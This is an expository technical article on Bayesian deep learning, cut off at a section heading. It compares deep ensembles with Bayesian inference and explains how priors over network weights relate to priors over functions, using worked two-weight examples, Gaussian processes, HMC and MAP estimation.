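# Priors over weights and priors over functions in deep ensembles

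## Deep ensembles and Bayesian inference

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share an architecture and training set but start from different random weights. Users average the networks' predictions and treat the disagreement between them as uncertainty, because the data have probably determined the answer where the networks agree and left it open where they diverge. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) established the standard form of the method, which became one of the most common ways to estimate the uncertainty of a network's prediction. The paper presented the method as non-Bayesian, but Bayesian inference is still the usual standard of comparison because it defines exactly what to predict when many models fit the same data. Specialists disagree about how closely an ensemble approximates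 it.

### Networks, priors and posteriors

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$ that turns an input $x$, such as an image, into an output. The weights $w$ are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine the function. The output is used to define a probabilistic prediction $p(y \mid x, w)$ for a label $y$. Regression models usually treat the label as the output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, while classification models use the softmax function to convert a list of output scores into class probabilities.

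The likelihood measures how well a setting of the weights explains the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which consist of $N$ inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w).$$

For a large network, very many settings of the weights explain the data about equally well. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them and weighs them. It needs a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller fixes before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

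$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}.$$

The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, $\mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$, which treats the weights as independent and gives each the variance $s^2$. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, objects that people choose it for convenience and wrongly regard it as neutral. With millions of weights, nearly all its mass lies in a thin spherical shell, which rarely matches the modeller's beliefs.

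To predict the label of a new input, the Bayesian averages over the whole posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Suppose the weights had only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the first gave a 90% chance that a photograph shows a cat and the second gave 20%, the posterior predictive probability of a cat would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. For a real network, nobody can evaluate the integral exactly. The standard workaround is to draw $M$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior and average their predictions, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p(y \mid x, w_m)$. A deep ensemble computes the same average, but its $w_m$ are the end points of separate training runs rather than draws from the posterior.

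### The ensemble algorithm

The procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Choose a network whose output defines a probability distribution over labels, and train it with a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, qualifies. For regression the network outputs both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the loss for each example is $\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + (y - \mu(x))^2 / 2\sigma^2(x)$.
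2. Draw $M$ random initialisations. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each network on the entire training set, independently of the others and with its own random shuffling of the examples. The runs can go in parallel.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each example, nudge the input by a small step $\epsilon$ (1% of the input range) in the direction that raises the loss, $x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})$, and train on $x'$ as well.
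5. Average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weights. In regression this yields a mixture of Gaussians, which the method replaces by a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. Older ensemble methods often also gave each member a resampled version of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made the results worse. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, their error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first five networks.

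Some of that gain needs no Bayesian explanation. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for predicting the El Niño climate cycle, points to Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that under a convex loss the averaged prediction scores at least as well as the members do on average. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applied deep ensembles to networks that predict directly from a table of examples, and found that the ensemble's log score was 1.7 to 3.1% better than its average member's within the range that pretraining covered. Only the size of that improvement is an empirical finding. Because the inequality already rules out a worse score, beating the average member is not evidence that an ensemble approximates a posterior.

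### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

The five steps above contain no explicit prior. One enters when the training adds weight decay, a pressure that keeps the weights small. To see why, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule and look for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. The denominator does not depend on $w$, so it drops out:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \left[ \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w) \right].$$

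With the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$, the second term is $-\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant. Flipping the sign gives

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left[ -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \frac{1}{2s^2} \lVert w \rVert^2 \right],$$

which is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the so-called L2 penalty. For regression with constant noise, multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ turns this into the sum of squared errors plus $(\sigma^2/s^2)\lVert w \rVert^2$. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) works through this case and reads the ratio of noise variance to prior variance as the strength of the regularisation. Noisy labels or a narrow prior call for a strong penalty.

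Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, apply the argument to ensembles. If every member minimises the loss with a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, every member is a local MAP estimate under the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$. The estimates are local because a network's loss has many minima, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Without a penalty, the same reasoning gives a flat prior, which is not a probability distribution over an unbounded space. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mentioned MAP training only as a possible extension to counter overfitting in regression.

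The scale of the implied prior is easy to get wrong because training software usually averages the loss over the $N$ examples instead of summing it. A penalty coefficient $\lambda$ then corresponds to a prior variance of $1/(N\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the variance is 0.2 for 50,000 examples and 0.02 for 500,000, whereas the variance of a real prior does not depend on the number of examples.

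Whether weight decay can be read as MAP inference also depends on the optimiser. In its original form, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) this produces exactly the same steps as an L2 penalty whose coefficient is the fraction divided by the learning rate. For Adam and its relatives, which rescale each weight's step by the size of its past gradients, no L2 coefficient reproduces the steps. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that even momentum breaks the equivalence. Loshchilov and Hutter also show that if the rescaling stayed fixed, weight decay would be equivalent to a penalty that is strongest on weights with large gradients. That penalty corresponds to a Gaussian with a different width for each weight,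 but the Gaussian is not strictly a prior because its widths come from gradients on the training data. The MAP reading is therefore exact when the loss itself contains the penalty and training reaches a minimum, but it is only a loose analogy for AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step.

### Gaussian processes

A modeller can also place a prior directly on functions instead of on weights. The standard tool is the Gaussian process. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define it in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the function values $f(x)$ at all possible inputs. The process is completely specified by a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$.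 With the popular kernel $k(x, x') = \exp(-\frac{1}{2}\lvert x - x' \rvert^2)$, function values are nearly equal at nearby inputs and almost uncorrelated at distant ones.

Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_*$ the new inputs. Write $K_{XX}$ for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $K_{*X}$ for those between new and training inputs, and so on. The posterior over the function values at $X_*$ is again Gaussian, with

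$$\text{mean} = K_{*X}\,(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y,$$

$$\text{covariance} = K_{**} - K_{*X}\,(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{X*}.$$

For a single training point at $x = 0$ with label 1, noise variance 0.1 and the kernel above, the posterior at $x = 0$ has mean 0.91 and variance 0.09. One unit away, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67. Three units away, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is very nearly 1, the prior variance. The covariance formula does not contain the labels, so in this model the uncertainty at a new input depends only on where the training inputs lie.

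If $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$ with fixed features $\phi$ and a Gaussian prior of covariance $\Sigma_p$ on $w$, then $f$ is a Gaussian process with kernel $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma_p\, \phi(x')$, so the prior over weights and the prior over functions give identical predictions. A neural network adjusts its features during training, so this equivalence does not carry over directly.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

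Outside such tractable models, comparing an ensemble with the true posterior requires samples from that posterior, and the reference method for drawing them is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains HMC through a frictionless puck sliding over a landscape. The puck's position is the weight vector and the landscape's height is $-\log[\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)]$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the puck a random momentum, simulates its path in many small steps, and accepts the end point with probability $\min[1, \exp(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})]$, where $H$ is the total energy. If the end point is rejected, the puck returns to its starting point. This test corrects for simulation errors, and a long enough run yields samples from the posterior.

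Sampling this way takes an enormous amount of computation for modern networks, because every small step needs a gradient over the full training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, a modest 20-layer network needed 70,248 steps for each sample, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

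HMC is only the best available approximation to the posterior, so a method that agrees with it may not match the exact posterior. About 91% of HMC's predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence test, but some individual weights failed it badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples on corrupted images and found that accuracy differed by up to 8% between the three independent runs on some corruptions.

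### Kinds of uncertainty, and how to score them

Uncertainty about a prediction has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, such as measurement error, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function is right, and more data would reduce it. An ensemble for regression separates them, as Hoffmann and Elster set out:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\mu_m(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

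where $\bar\mu(x)$ is the average of the members' means. If five members predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with variance 0.04, the aleatoric part is 0.04 and the epistemic part 0.02. The prior matters most for the epistemic part. Far from the training data the likelihood barely constrains the function, and what remains is mostly the prior, as in the Gaussian process example three units from its only data point.

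Researchers mostly judge uncertainty estimates by three scores:

- Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the true labels of test examples. Lower is better, and confident errors cost most: a probability of 0.9 on the right class costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.
- Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. The usual version sorts predictions into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps.
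- AUROC for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the chance that a randomly chosen input unlike the training data gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the foreign inputs, and HMC reached 0.88 against 0.85 for a deep ensemble.

None of these scores measures distance from the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues warn that a method can do well on all the usual benchmarks and still approximate the Bayesian average poorly.

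Training a deep ensemble with weight decay involves two distributions over weights. The penalty corresponds to one, and each member's random initialisation is drawn from the other. Nothing in the recipe makes the two match. Each implies a distribution over the functions that the network computes, and Wilson (2026) stresses in *Gaussian Processes* that the functions are what matter for prediction. A Gaussian process specifies a distribution over functions directly. A prior can therefore be placed on the weights or on the functions, and it is not obvious which of these, if either, a trained ensemble reflects.

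## How a prior over weights becomes a prior over functions

Anyone who draws a network's weights at random and then runs the network has drawn a random function. A prior over weights therefore always brings a prior over functions with it, whether or not the modeller has thought about the second one. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, define it as

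$$P_f(B) = \int \mathbb{1}\{f_w \in B\}\, dP(w),$$

where $f_w$ is the function that the network computes with weights $w$. The probability of a set $B$ of functions is the total prior probability of all the weights whose functions lie in $B$. This distribution is the implied prior, which mathematicians call the pushforward of the weight prior.

One can sample from the implied prior $P_f$ without a formula for it, by drawing $w$ from $p(w)$ and computing the network's outputs at the inputs of interest. If the weights are initialised from the same prior, $P_f$ is the output distribution of freshly initialised networks, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out. The untrained members of a deep ensemble are therefore samples from the prior over functions implied by the initialisation, not the one implied by the weight-decay penalty.

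### A network with two weights

A simple example is the model $f(x) = u\,v\,x$, a linear network with two layers of one neuron each. Its weights $u$ and $v$ have independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ priors. Every function it can compute is a straight line through the origin with slope $b = uv$, so a prior over these functions is a prior over $b$.

For a fixed $v$, the slope has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, v^2)$. Averaging over $v$ gives

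$$p(b) = \int \varphi(v)\, \frac{1}{|v|}\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{b}{v}\right) dv = \frac{K_0(|b|)}{\pi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind, a standard special function. The density grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero, because the slope is tiny whenever either weight is. Far from zero it falls roughly like $e^{-|b|}$, much more slowly than a Gaussian. The implied prior has mean 0 and variance 1, exactly like $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, but it puts 22% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, against 8% for the Gaussian, and 2% beyond $\pm 3$, against 0.3%.

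*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives the exact prior density of the output for ReLU networks of any depth and finite width, whose neurons compute $\max(z, 0)$. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, rewrite this density as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, the same form that averaging over $v$ produces above. They show that its tails fall at least as fast as $\exp(-\kappa r^{2/d})$, where $r$ is the distance from zero, $d$ is the number of layers and $\kappa$ is a constant, so the bound loosens as layers are added. With $d = 2$ the exponent is 1, which matches $K_0$. Without bias terms, the network also has a positive probability of outputting exactly zero. For example, in a network with one hidden layer of three neurons, all three are inactive at a given input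 in one prior draw out of eight, which makes the output 0.

### Many weights, one function

Different weights can give the same slope. The pairs $(1, 1)$, $(0.5, 2)$ and $(-1, -1)$ all give $b = 1$, and so does every other point on the curve $uv = 1$. Multiplying $u$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ does not change the line.

Realistic networks have many such freedoms. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey them by architecture:

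- Permutation. Swapping two neurons of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes nothing in the output. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 orderings.
- Positive rescaling. A ReLU neuron's output doubles when its incoming weights double, so halving the outgoing weights restores the function.
- Sign flips. The activation function tanh satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so reversing the signs of both incoming and outgoing weights has no effect. With the permutations, this gives a layer of 10 tanh neurons about 3.7 billion equivalent settings.
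- Matrix changes. Between two purely linear layers one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse. The attention layers of transformers have a freedom of this kind too.

For tanh networks, under known conditions, two weight settings give the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. ReLU networks can also compute the same function at weight settings that no rescaling or permutation connects. For example, the neuron $\max(ax + b, 0)$ computes the zero function at both $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$.

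These redundancies affect which weights training finds. Suppose several members of an ensemble fit the single observation $y = 1$ at $x = 1$ with no weight decay. Gradient descent on $(1 - uv)^2$ changes $u$ in proportion to $(1-uv)v$ and $v$ in proportion to $(1-uv)u$, so with very small steps $u^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value. This is an example of the conserved quantities that Zhao and colleagues trace to symmetry. A member that starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$ ends at $(1, 1)$, one that starts at $(1, -0.5)$ ends at about $(1.20, 0.83)$, and one that starts at $(-0.4, -1.2)$ ends at about $(-0.74, -1.35)$. The three members have different weights, but each computes $f(x) = x$, so their predictions are identical. A training term that pushes the members' weights apart could likewise do nothing more than move them along the curve $uv = 1$, leaving their predictions unchanged.

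Weight decay removes some of the freedom in choosing $u$ and $v$. Among all pairs with the same product, $u^2 + v^2$ is smallest when $|u| = |v|$, so only one pair and its negative minimise the penalty. Similarly, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer has exactly as many neurons as the true function requires, the weights that minimise the penalised loss are unique up to permutation.

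The two-weight model is a counterexample to Rügamer's further conclusion that the posterior itself shrinks onto those permuted copies as the data grow. If unlimited data fixed the slope at exactly 1, the likelihood would be the same everywhere on the curve $uv = 1$, and a Gaussian prior of fixed width would only mildly favour the balanced pairs. The posterior variance of $v$ would be $K_1(1)/K_0(1) \approx 1.43$, and even on the positive half of the curve the standard deviation of $v$ would be 0.48. A ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled in the same way. Rügamer's conclusion does hold if the prior narrows as the data grow, as it effectively does when software averages the loss over examples and keeps the penalty coefficient constant.

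Surplus neurons let the weights vary without changing the function or the weight decay penalty. For example, a neuron with incoming and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$ can split into two with weights $(0.6, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$, which together contribute $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The sum of squared weights is 2 either way. In general, the copies are the original weights times $\sqrt{c_m}$, where the shares $c_m$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Rügamer sampled posteriors for networks up to eight times the necessary width, with training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples, and the sampled shares closely followed the predicted distribution. The weights can therefore remain uncertain however large the training set, even when the function is fully known.

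### Exact averages agree in both spaces

None of this redundancy affects an exact Bayesian prediction. The reason is that the likelihood depends on the weights only through the function, so it can be written $L(f_w)$. The posterior probability that the function lies in a set $B$ is then

$$P(f \in B \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\int \mathbb{1}\{f_w \in B\}\, L(f_w)\, dP(w)}{\int L(f_w)\, dP(w)} = \frac{\int_B L(f)\, dP_f(f)}{\int L(f)\, dP_f(f)}.$$

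The middle expression updates the prior over weights and then maps the resulting posterior to functions. The right-hand expression applies Bayes' rule directly to the implied prior over functions. Both give the same posterior over functions, so all predictions that average over it are the same too.

In the two-weight model, take the observation $y = 1$ at $x = 1$ with noise variance 0.25. Working with weights, one can fix $v$ first. The slope then has a Gaussian prior of variance $v^2$ and a posterior mean of $v^2/(v^2 + 0.25)$. Averaging these means over $v$, each weighted by $\varphi(v)$ times the probability density of the observation given $v$, yields 0.617. Working with the slope alone, one computes

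$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid y] = \frac{\int b\, K_0(|b|)\, e^{-2(1-b)^2}\, db}{\int K_0(|b|)\, e^{-2(1-b)^2}\, db},$$

which is also 0.617. Both routes give a posterior variance of 0.23.

Equivalent copies in the weight posterior make sampling harder, because a chain that moves from one copy to another gains no new information. They also make it unnecessary to explore the whole posterior. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports a theoretical result by Wiese and colleagues that, because of the symmetries, samples from a small subset of the posterior's modes are enough to target the exact posterior predictive.

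The agreement holds for the exact posterior, but approximations can lose it. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) object in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* that current approximate posteriors give different densities to weights that encode the same function. For example, in the two-weight model, the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, here at $u = v = 0.87$. Sampling weights from that Gaussian gives slopes with mean 0.58 and variance 0.39, whereas the exact variance is 0.23. Much of the excess variance arises because the equivalent weights lie on a curve, while the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that leaves the curve.

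### The most probable point depends on the coordinates

Ordinary training looks for a peak of the posterior instead of averaging over it, and a peak in weight space need not be a peak in function space.

For the two-weight model, the weight-space MAP estimate minimises

$$2(1 - uv)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2).$$

For a given slope $b$, the second term is smallest when the weights are balanced, where it equals $|b|$. The problem reduces to minimising $2(1-b)^2 + |b|$, which gives $b = 0.75$ and $u = v = \pm 0.87$. A Gaussian prior on the two weights thus acts on the MAP slope like a penalty on its absolute value, and any observation between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ would give a slope of exactly zero. Every ensemble member trained on this objective ends at one of the two balanced pairs (apart from the rare start with $u = -v$), so the ensemble predicts a slope of 0.75 with no disagreement between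 members.

In function space, the posterior density of the slope is proportional to $K_0(|b|)\,e^{-2(1-b)^2}$, which is infinite at $b = 0$. The most probable slope is therefore 0, and it would still be 0 if the observation had been 5 or 500. The density also has a finite peak near 0.57. The infinite peak is so thin that only about 2% of the posterior probability lies within 0.01 of zero.

Such disagreements arise because a density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. If $\theta' = R(\theta)$ is another way of writing the same parameter, the density becomes $p'(\theta') = p(\theta)/|d\theta'/d\theta|$. The extra factor can move the peak anywhere, but it doesn't change averages. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) uses the transformation $\theta' = (\theta - \theta_0)^3$, whose derivative is zero at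 $\theta_0$, to make an arbitrary $\theta_0$ the MAP estimate regardless of the data. For example, if we describe a line by $(b - 7)^3$ instead of by its slope $b$, the most probable slope becomes 7, while the posterior mean of the slope stays the same.

One proposed fix is to measure volume with a rule that changes along with the coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that the peaks of a density defined this way do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The modeller still has to choose the rule, though, and a different rule can give a different peak.

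### Equal mean and variance, different predictions

A modeller could put a prior directly on the slope instead of on the weights. The obvious choice is $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, which has the same mean and variance as the implied prior. The posterior is then Gaussian, with mean $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$ and variance 0.2.

| | $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on $u$ and on $v$ | $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on the slope |
|---|---|---|
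| Prior mean and variance of the slope | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| MAP slope when training adjusts $u$ and $v$ | 0.75 | – |
| Most probable slope | 0 | 0.8 |
| Posterior mean slope | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| Posterior variance of the slope | 0.23 | 0.2 |

The implied prior pulls the estimate further towards zero because it has so much of its probability there. The order reverses with a larger observation. At $y = 5$, the Gaussian prior gives a posterior mean of 4.0, while the implied prior gives about 4.7 because its tails are heavier. Matching the first two moments of a prior over functions is therefore not enough to match its predictions, even with one degree of freedom and one data point.

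### Whether the prior over functions is the one that matters

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, made the best-known case for judging priors by the functions they imply. They write that "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning." It gains meaning only when combined with an architecture, and the resulting distribution over functions controls how the model generalises. They distinguish this distribution's support, which is the range of datasets to which it gives nonzero probability, from its inductive biases, which are the relative probabilities within that range. A good model has very wide support and concentrates its probability on plausible solutions.

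They illustrate the difference with a Gaussian process, which has no weights. Trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, it fitted the training set perfectly but scored 10.4% on the test set, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same model scored 54.3%. It could fit random labels, but they were improbable under its prior. Neural networks behave the same way, which had puzzled researchers.

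The small example illustrates the claim about isolated weight priors. Standard normal priors on each weight lead to a posterior mean of 0.62 when the slope is $uv$ and 0.8 when it is a single weight. Conversely, the priors $\mathcal{N}(0, 4)$ on $u$ and $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.25)$ on $v$ imply the same distribution of slopes as two standard normals, and therefore the same predictions. Wilson and Izmailov find a similar degeneracy in ReLU networks, where different prior variances in different layers can combine to affect only the scale of the output.

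They also hold that broad Gaussian priors over weights, combined with a sensible architecture, imply good priors over functions. They computed how strongly the outputs of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, correlate for pairs of handwritten digits when its weights are random. Pairs from the same class had higher correlations than pairs from different classes for every prior width they tried. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%. These results are good evidence that architecture supplies useful structure before training, but weaker evidence that the implied prior as a whole is good. Correlations are second moments, and the two slope priors above have the same second moments but give posterior means that differ by 0.18.

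Wilson and Izmailov concede that a prior can give the weights the wrong scale. With the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 10\,I)$ on a 20-layer network, a typical function drawn from the implied prior assigns almost all of CIFAR-10 to one class, which Wenzel and colleagues had presented as a sign of a poor prior. Wilson and Izmailov reply that only the output scale is wrong, and that either a narrower prior or a modest amount of data corrects it. They consider the prior's correlations between function values at different inputs more important, because these still shape the posterior even for very large datasets.

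Because a network's function determines its predictions, only the prior over functions matters when we average predictions over the whole posterior. This is not true of a trained network. With the prior $K_0(|b|)/\pi$ directly on a single weight $b$, the MAP estimate of $b$ is 0. Writing $b$ as $uv$, with standard normal priors on $u$ and $v$, changes the estimate to 0.75, although the prior and exact posterior over functions stay the same. The estimates differ because the penalty acts on the weights. The members of a deep ensemble are trained networks, so they can depend on how the model is parameterized even when the prior over functions does not.

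*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) argues that if the prior over weights is truly vague, each setting counts in proportion to its likelihood, so the averaging happens in function space and is invariant to reparametrisation. The average is invariant if one converts a given prior to the new coordinates with the correct change-of-variables factor, but not if one chooses a new vague prior in each set of coordinates. In the two-weight model, a uniform prior on $u$ and $v$ between $-10$ and $10$ implies a slope density proportional to $\log(100/|b|)$ and a posterior mean of 0.93. A uniform prior on the slope between $-100$ and $100$ covers the same lines but gives a posterior mean of 1.00. The difference is small here, but no single distribution can be called vague over both the weights and the slope.

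*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adopts the function-space view and adds the practical reason that knowledge about a problem is hard to express as a distribution over weights. Wilson and Izmailov were wary of replacing the implied prior with a Gaussian process, because they think making a network resemble one could remove the properties that make networks useful. A neural network learns from the data which inputs to treat as similar, whereas a standard Gaussian process has a fixed kernel.

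### Searching for the most probable function

If functions are what count, training could look for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Qiu and colleagues worked out what that involves. When only isolated settings of the weights share a function, the change of coordinates turns the objective into

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \mathcal{J}(w), \qquad \mathcal{J}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_X}\!\left[ J_w(x)^\top J_w(x) \right],$$

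where $J_w(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output at $x$ with respect to the weights. The first two terms are ordinary MAP training. The third rewards weights at which the function responds weakly to small changes, because a whole neighbourhood of weights is then squeezed into a small region of function space and the density there is high. This tends to favour flat minima of the loss.

The distribution $p_X$ determines the inputs at which we compare functions. We need it because a density over functions on an infinite set of inputs has no meaning until we choose how to measure distance between functions. The function-space optimum depends on $p_X$ but not on the coordinates used for the weights.

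Qiu and colleagues first tested the objective under favorable conditions, with data generated from the model's own prior and noise level. The model was a sum of 200 sine and cosine waves with coefficients $\tanh(\theta_i)$. The function-space search found more probable functions than weight-space MAP and had a lower test error across a wide range of sample sizes. Its training error stayed near 0.1, the true noise level, while weight-space MAP fitted the noise when data were scarce. The function-space search lost its advantage when they restricted $p_X$ to a narrow interval that did not reflect the test inputs, or when they assumed ten times too much noise. Assuming too much noise made it underfit severely, while weight-space MAP was much less sensitive to that error.

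Symmetries in neural networks cause a more basic difficulty. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a linear transformation $S$ of the weights never changes the function, then $\mathcal{J}$ is singular at every $w$ that $S$ leaves unchanged. Its determinant is then zero, and the objective can become infinite regardless of the data. Swapping two neurons leaves $w$ unchanged when the neurons are identical, so nearly every network has such spurious optima. Continuous rescalings make $\mathcal{J}$ singular everywhere, but this is harmless in itself, and one can ignore the directions in weight space that never affect the function. In the two-weight model, reversing both signs leaves only $u = v = 0$ unchanged, and the density is infinite there.

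They fix this by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to the diagonal of $\mathcal{J}$ before taking the determinant. This keeps the objective finite, but the answer may depend on $\epsilon$. With the comparison made at $x = 1$, the best slope for the two-weight model is 0.64 when $\epsilon = 1$, but it is 0 again when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.15. At such small values, one observation cannot outweigh the finite bonus at the origin, though more data eventually would.

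The most probable function is the mode of the distribution whose mean one wants, but Qiu and colleagues found that it is closer to that mean than the weight-space mode only under some priors. In a regression with two Gaussian bumps whose heights were exponentials of the weights, the function-space mode was closer when the weight prior was wide, and the weight-space mode was closer when it was narrow. In the two-weight model, the weight-space estimate is much closer to the true mean of 0.62, at 0.75 compared with 0 for the function-space estimate.

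The determinant is impractical to compute for large networks, so Qiu and colleagues approximated it with a penalty on how much the outputs change when random noise is added to the weights. In their 2023 experiments, this approximation had a lower test error than weight-space MAP on seven of eight small regression datasets. With a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost unchanged (96.4% against 96.3% for weight-space MAP), and calibration error fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. They had expected little more than this, because nobody can write down a prior that matches how real images arose. They also question how much the coordinate problem matters in practice, since nobody changes a network's parametrisation halfway through training, and today's architectures and optimisers were developed around the standard one.

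## What an ordinary deep ensemble approximates

Each member of a deep ensemble is a single set of weights found by training, whereas the Bayesian prediction averages over a distribution of weights. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that the ensemble's prediction still comes close to the Bayesian one. With the usual priors, most of a network's posterior probability lies around weights that fit the data well, and these weights fall into many separate regions, or basins. Training from a random start finds one of these basins, so each member is roughly a sample from the posterior.

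The argument is easier to test if we split the posterior predictive by basin:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_i P_i\, \bar p_i(y \mid x),$$

where $P_i$ is the posterior probability that the weights lie in basin $i$ and $\bar p_i$ is the average prediction over that basin. A deep ensemble computes $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p(y \mid x, w_m)$ instead. This is a good substitute if four premises hold:

1. Many basins matter. Several of them have a substantial $P_i$ and make different predictions.
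2. Training from different random starts leads to different basins.
3. Equal weighting is good enough, which means that members land in each basin about as often as $P_i$ requires.
4. One point can stand for a basin, so that $p(y \mid x, w_m)$ is close to $\bar p_i(y \mid x)$.

### Different starts, different functions

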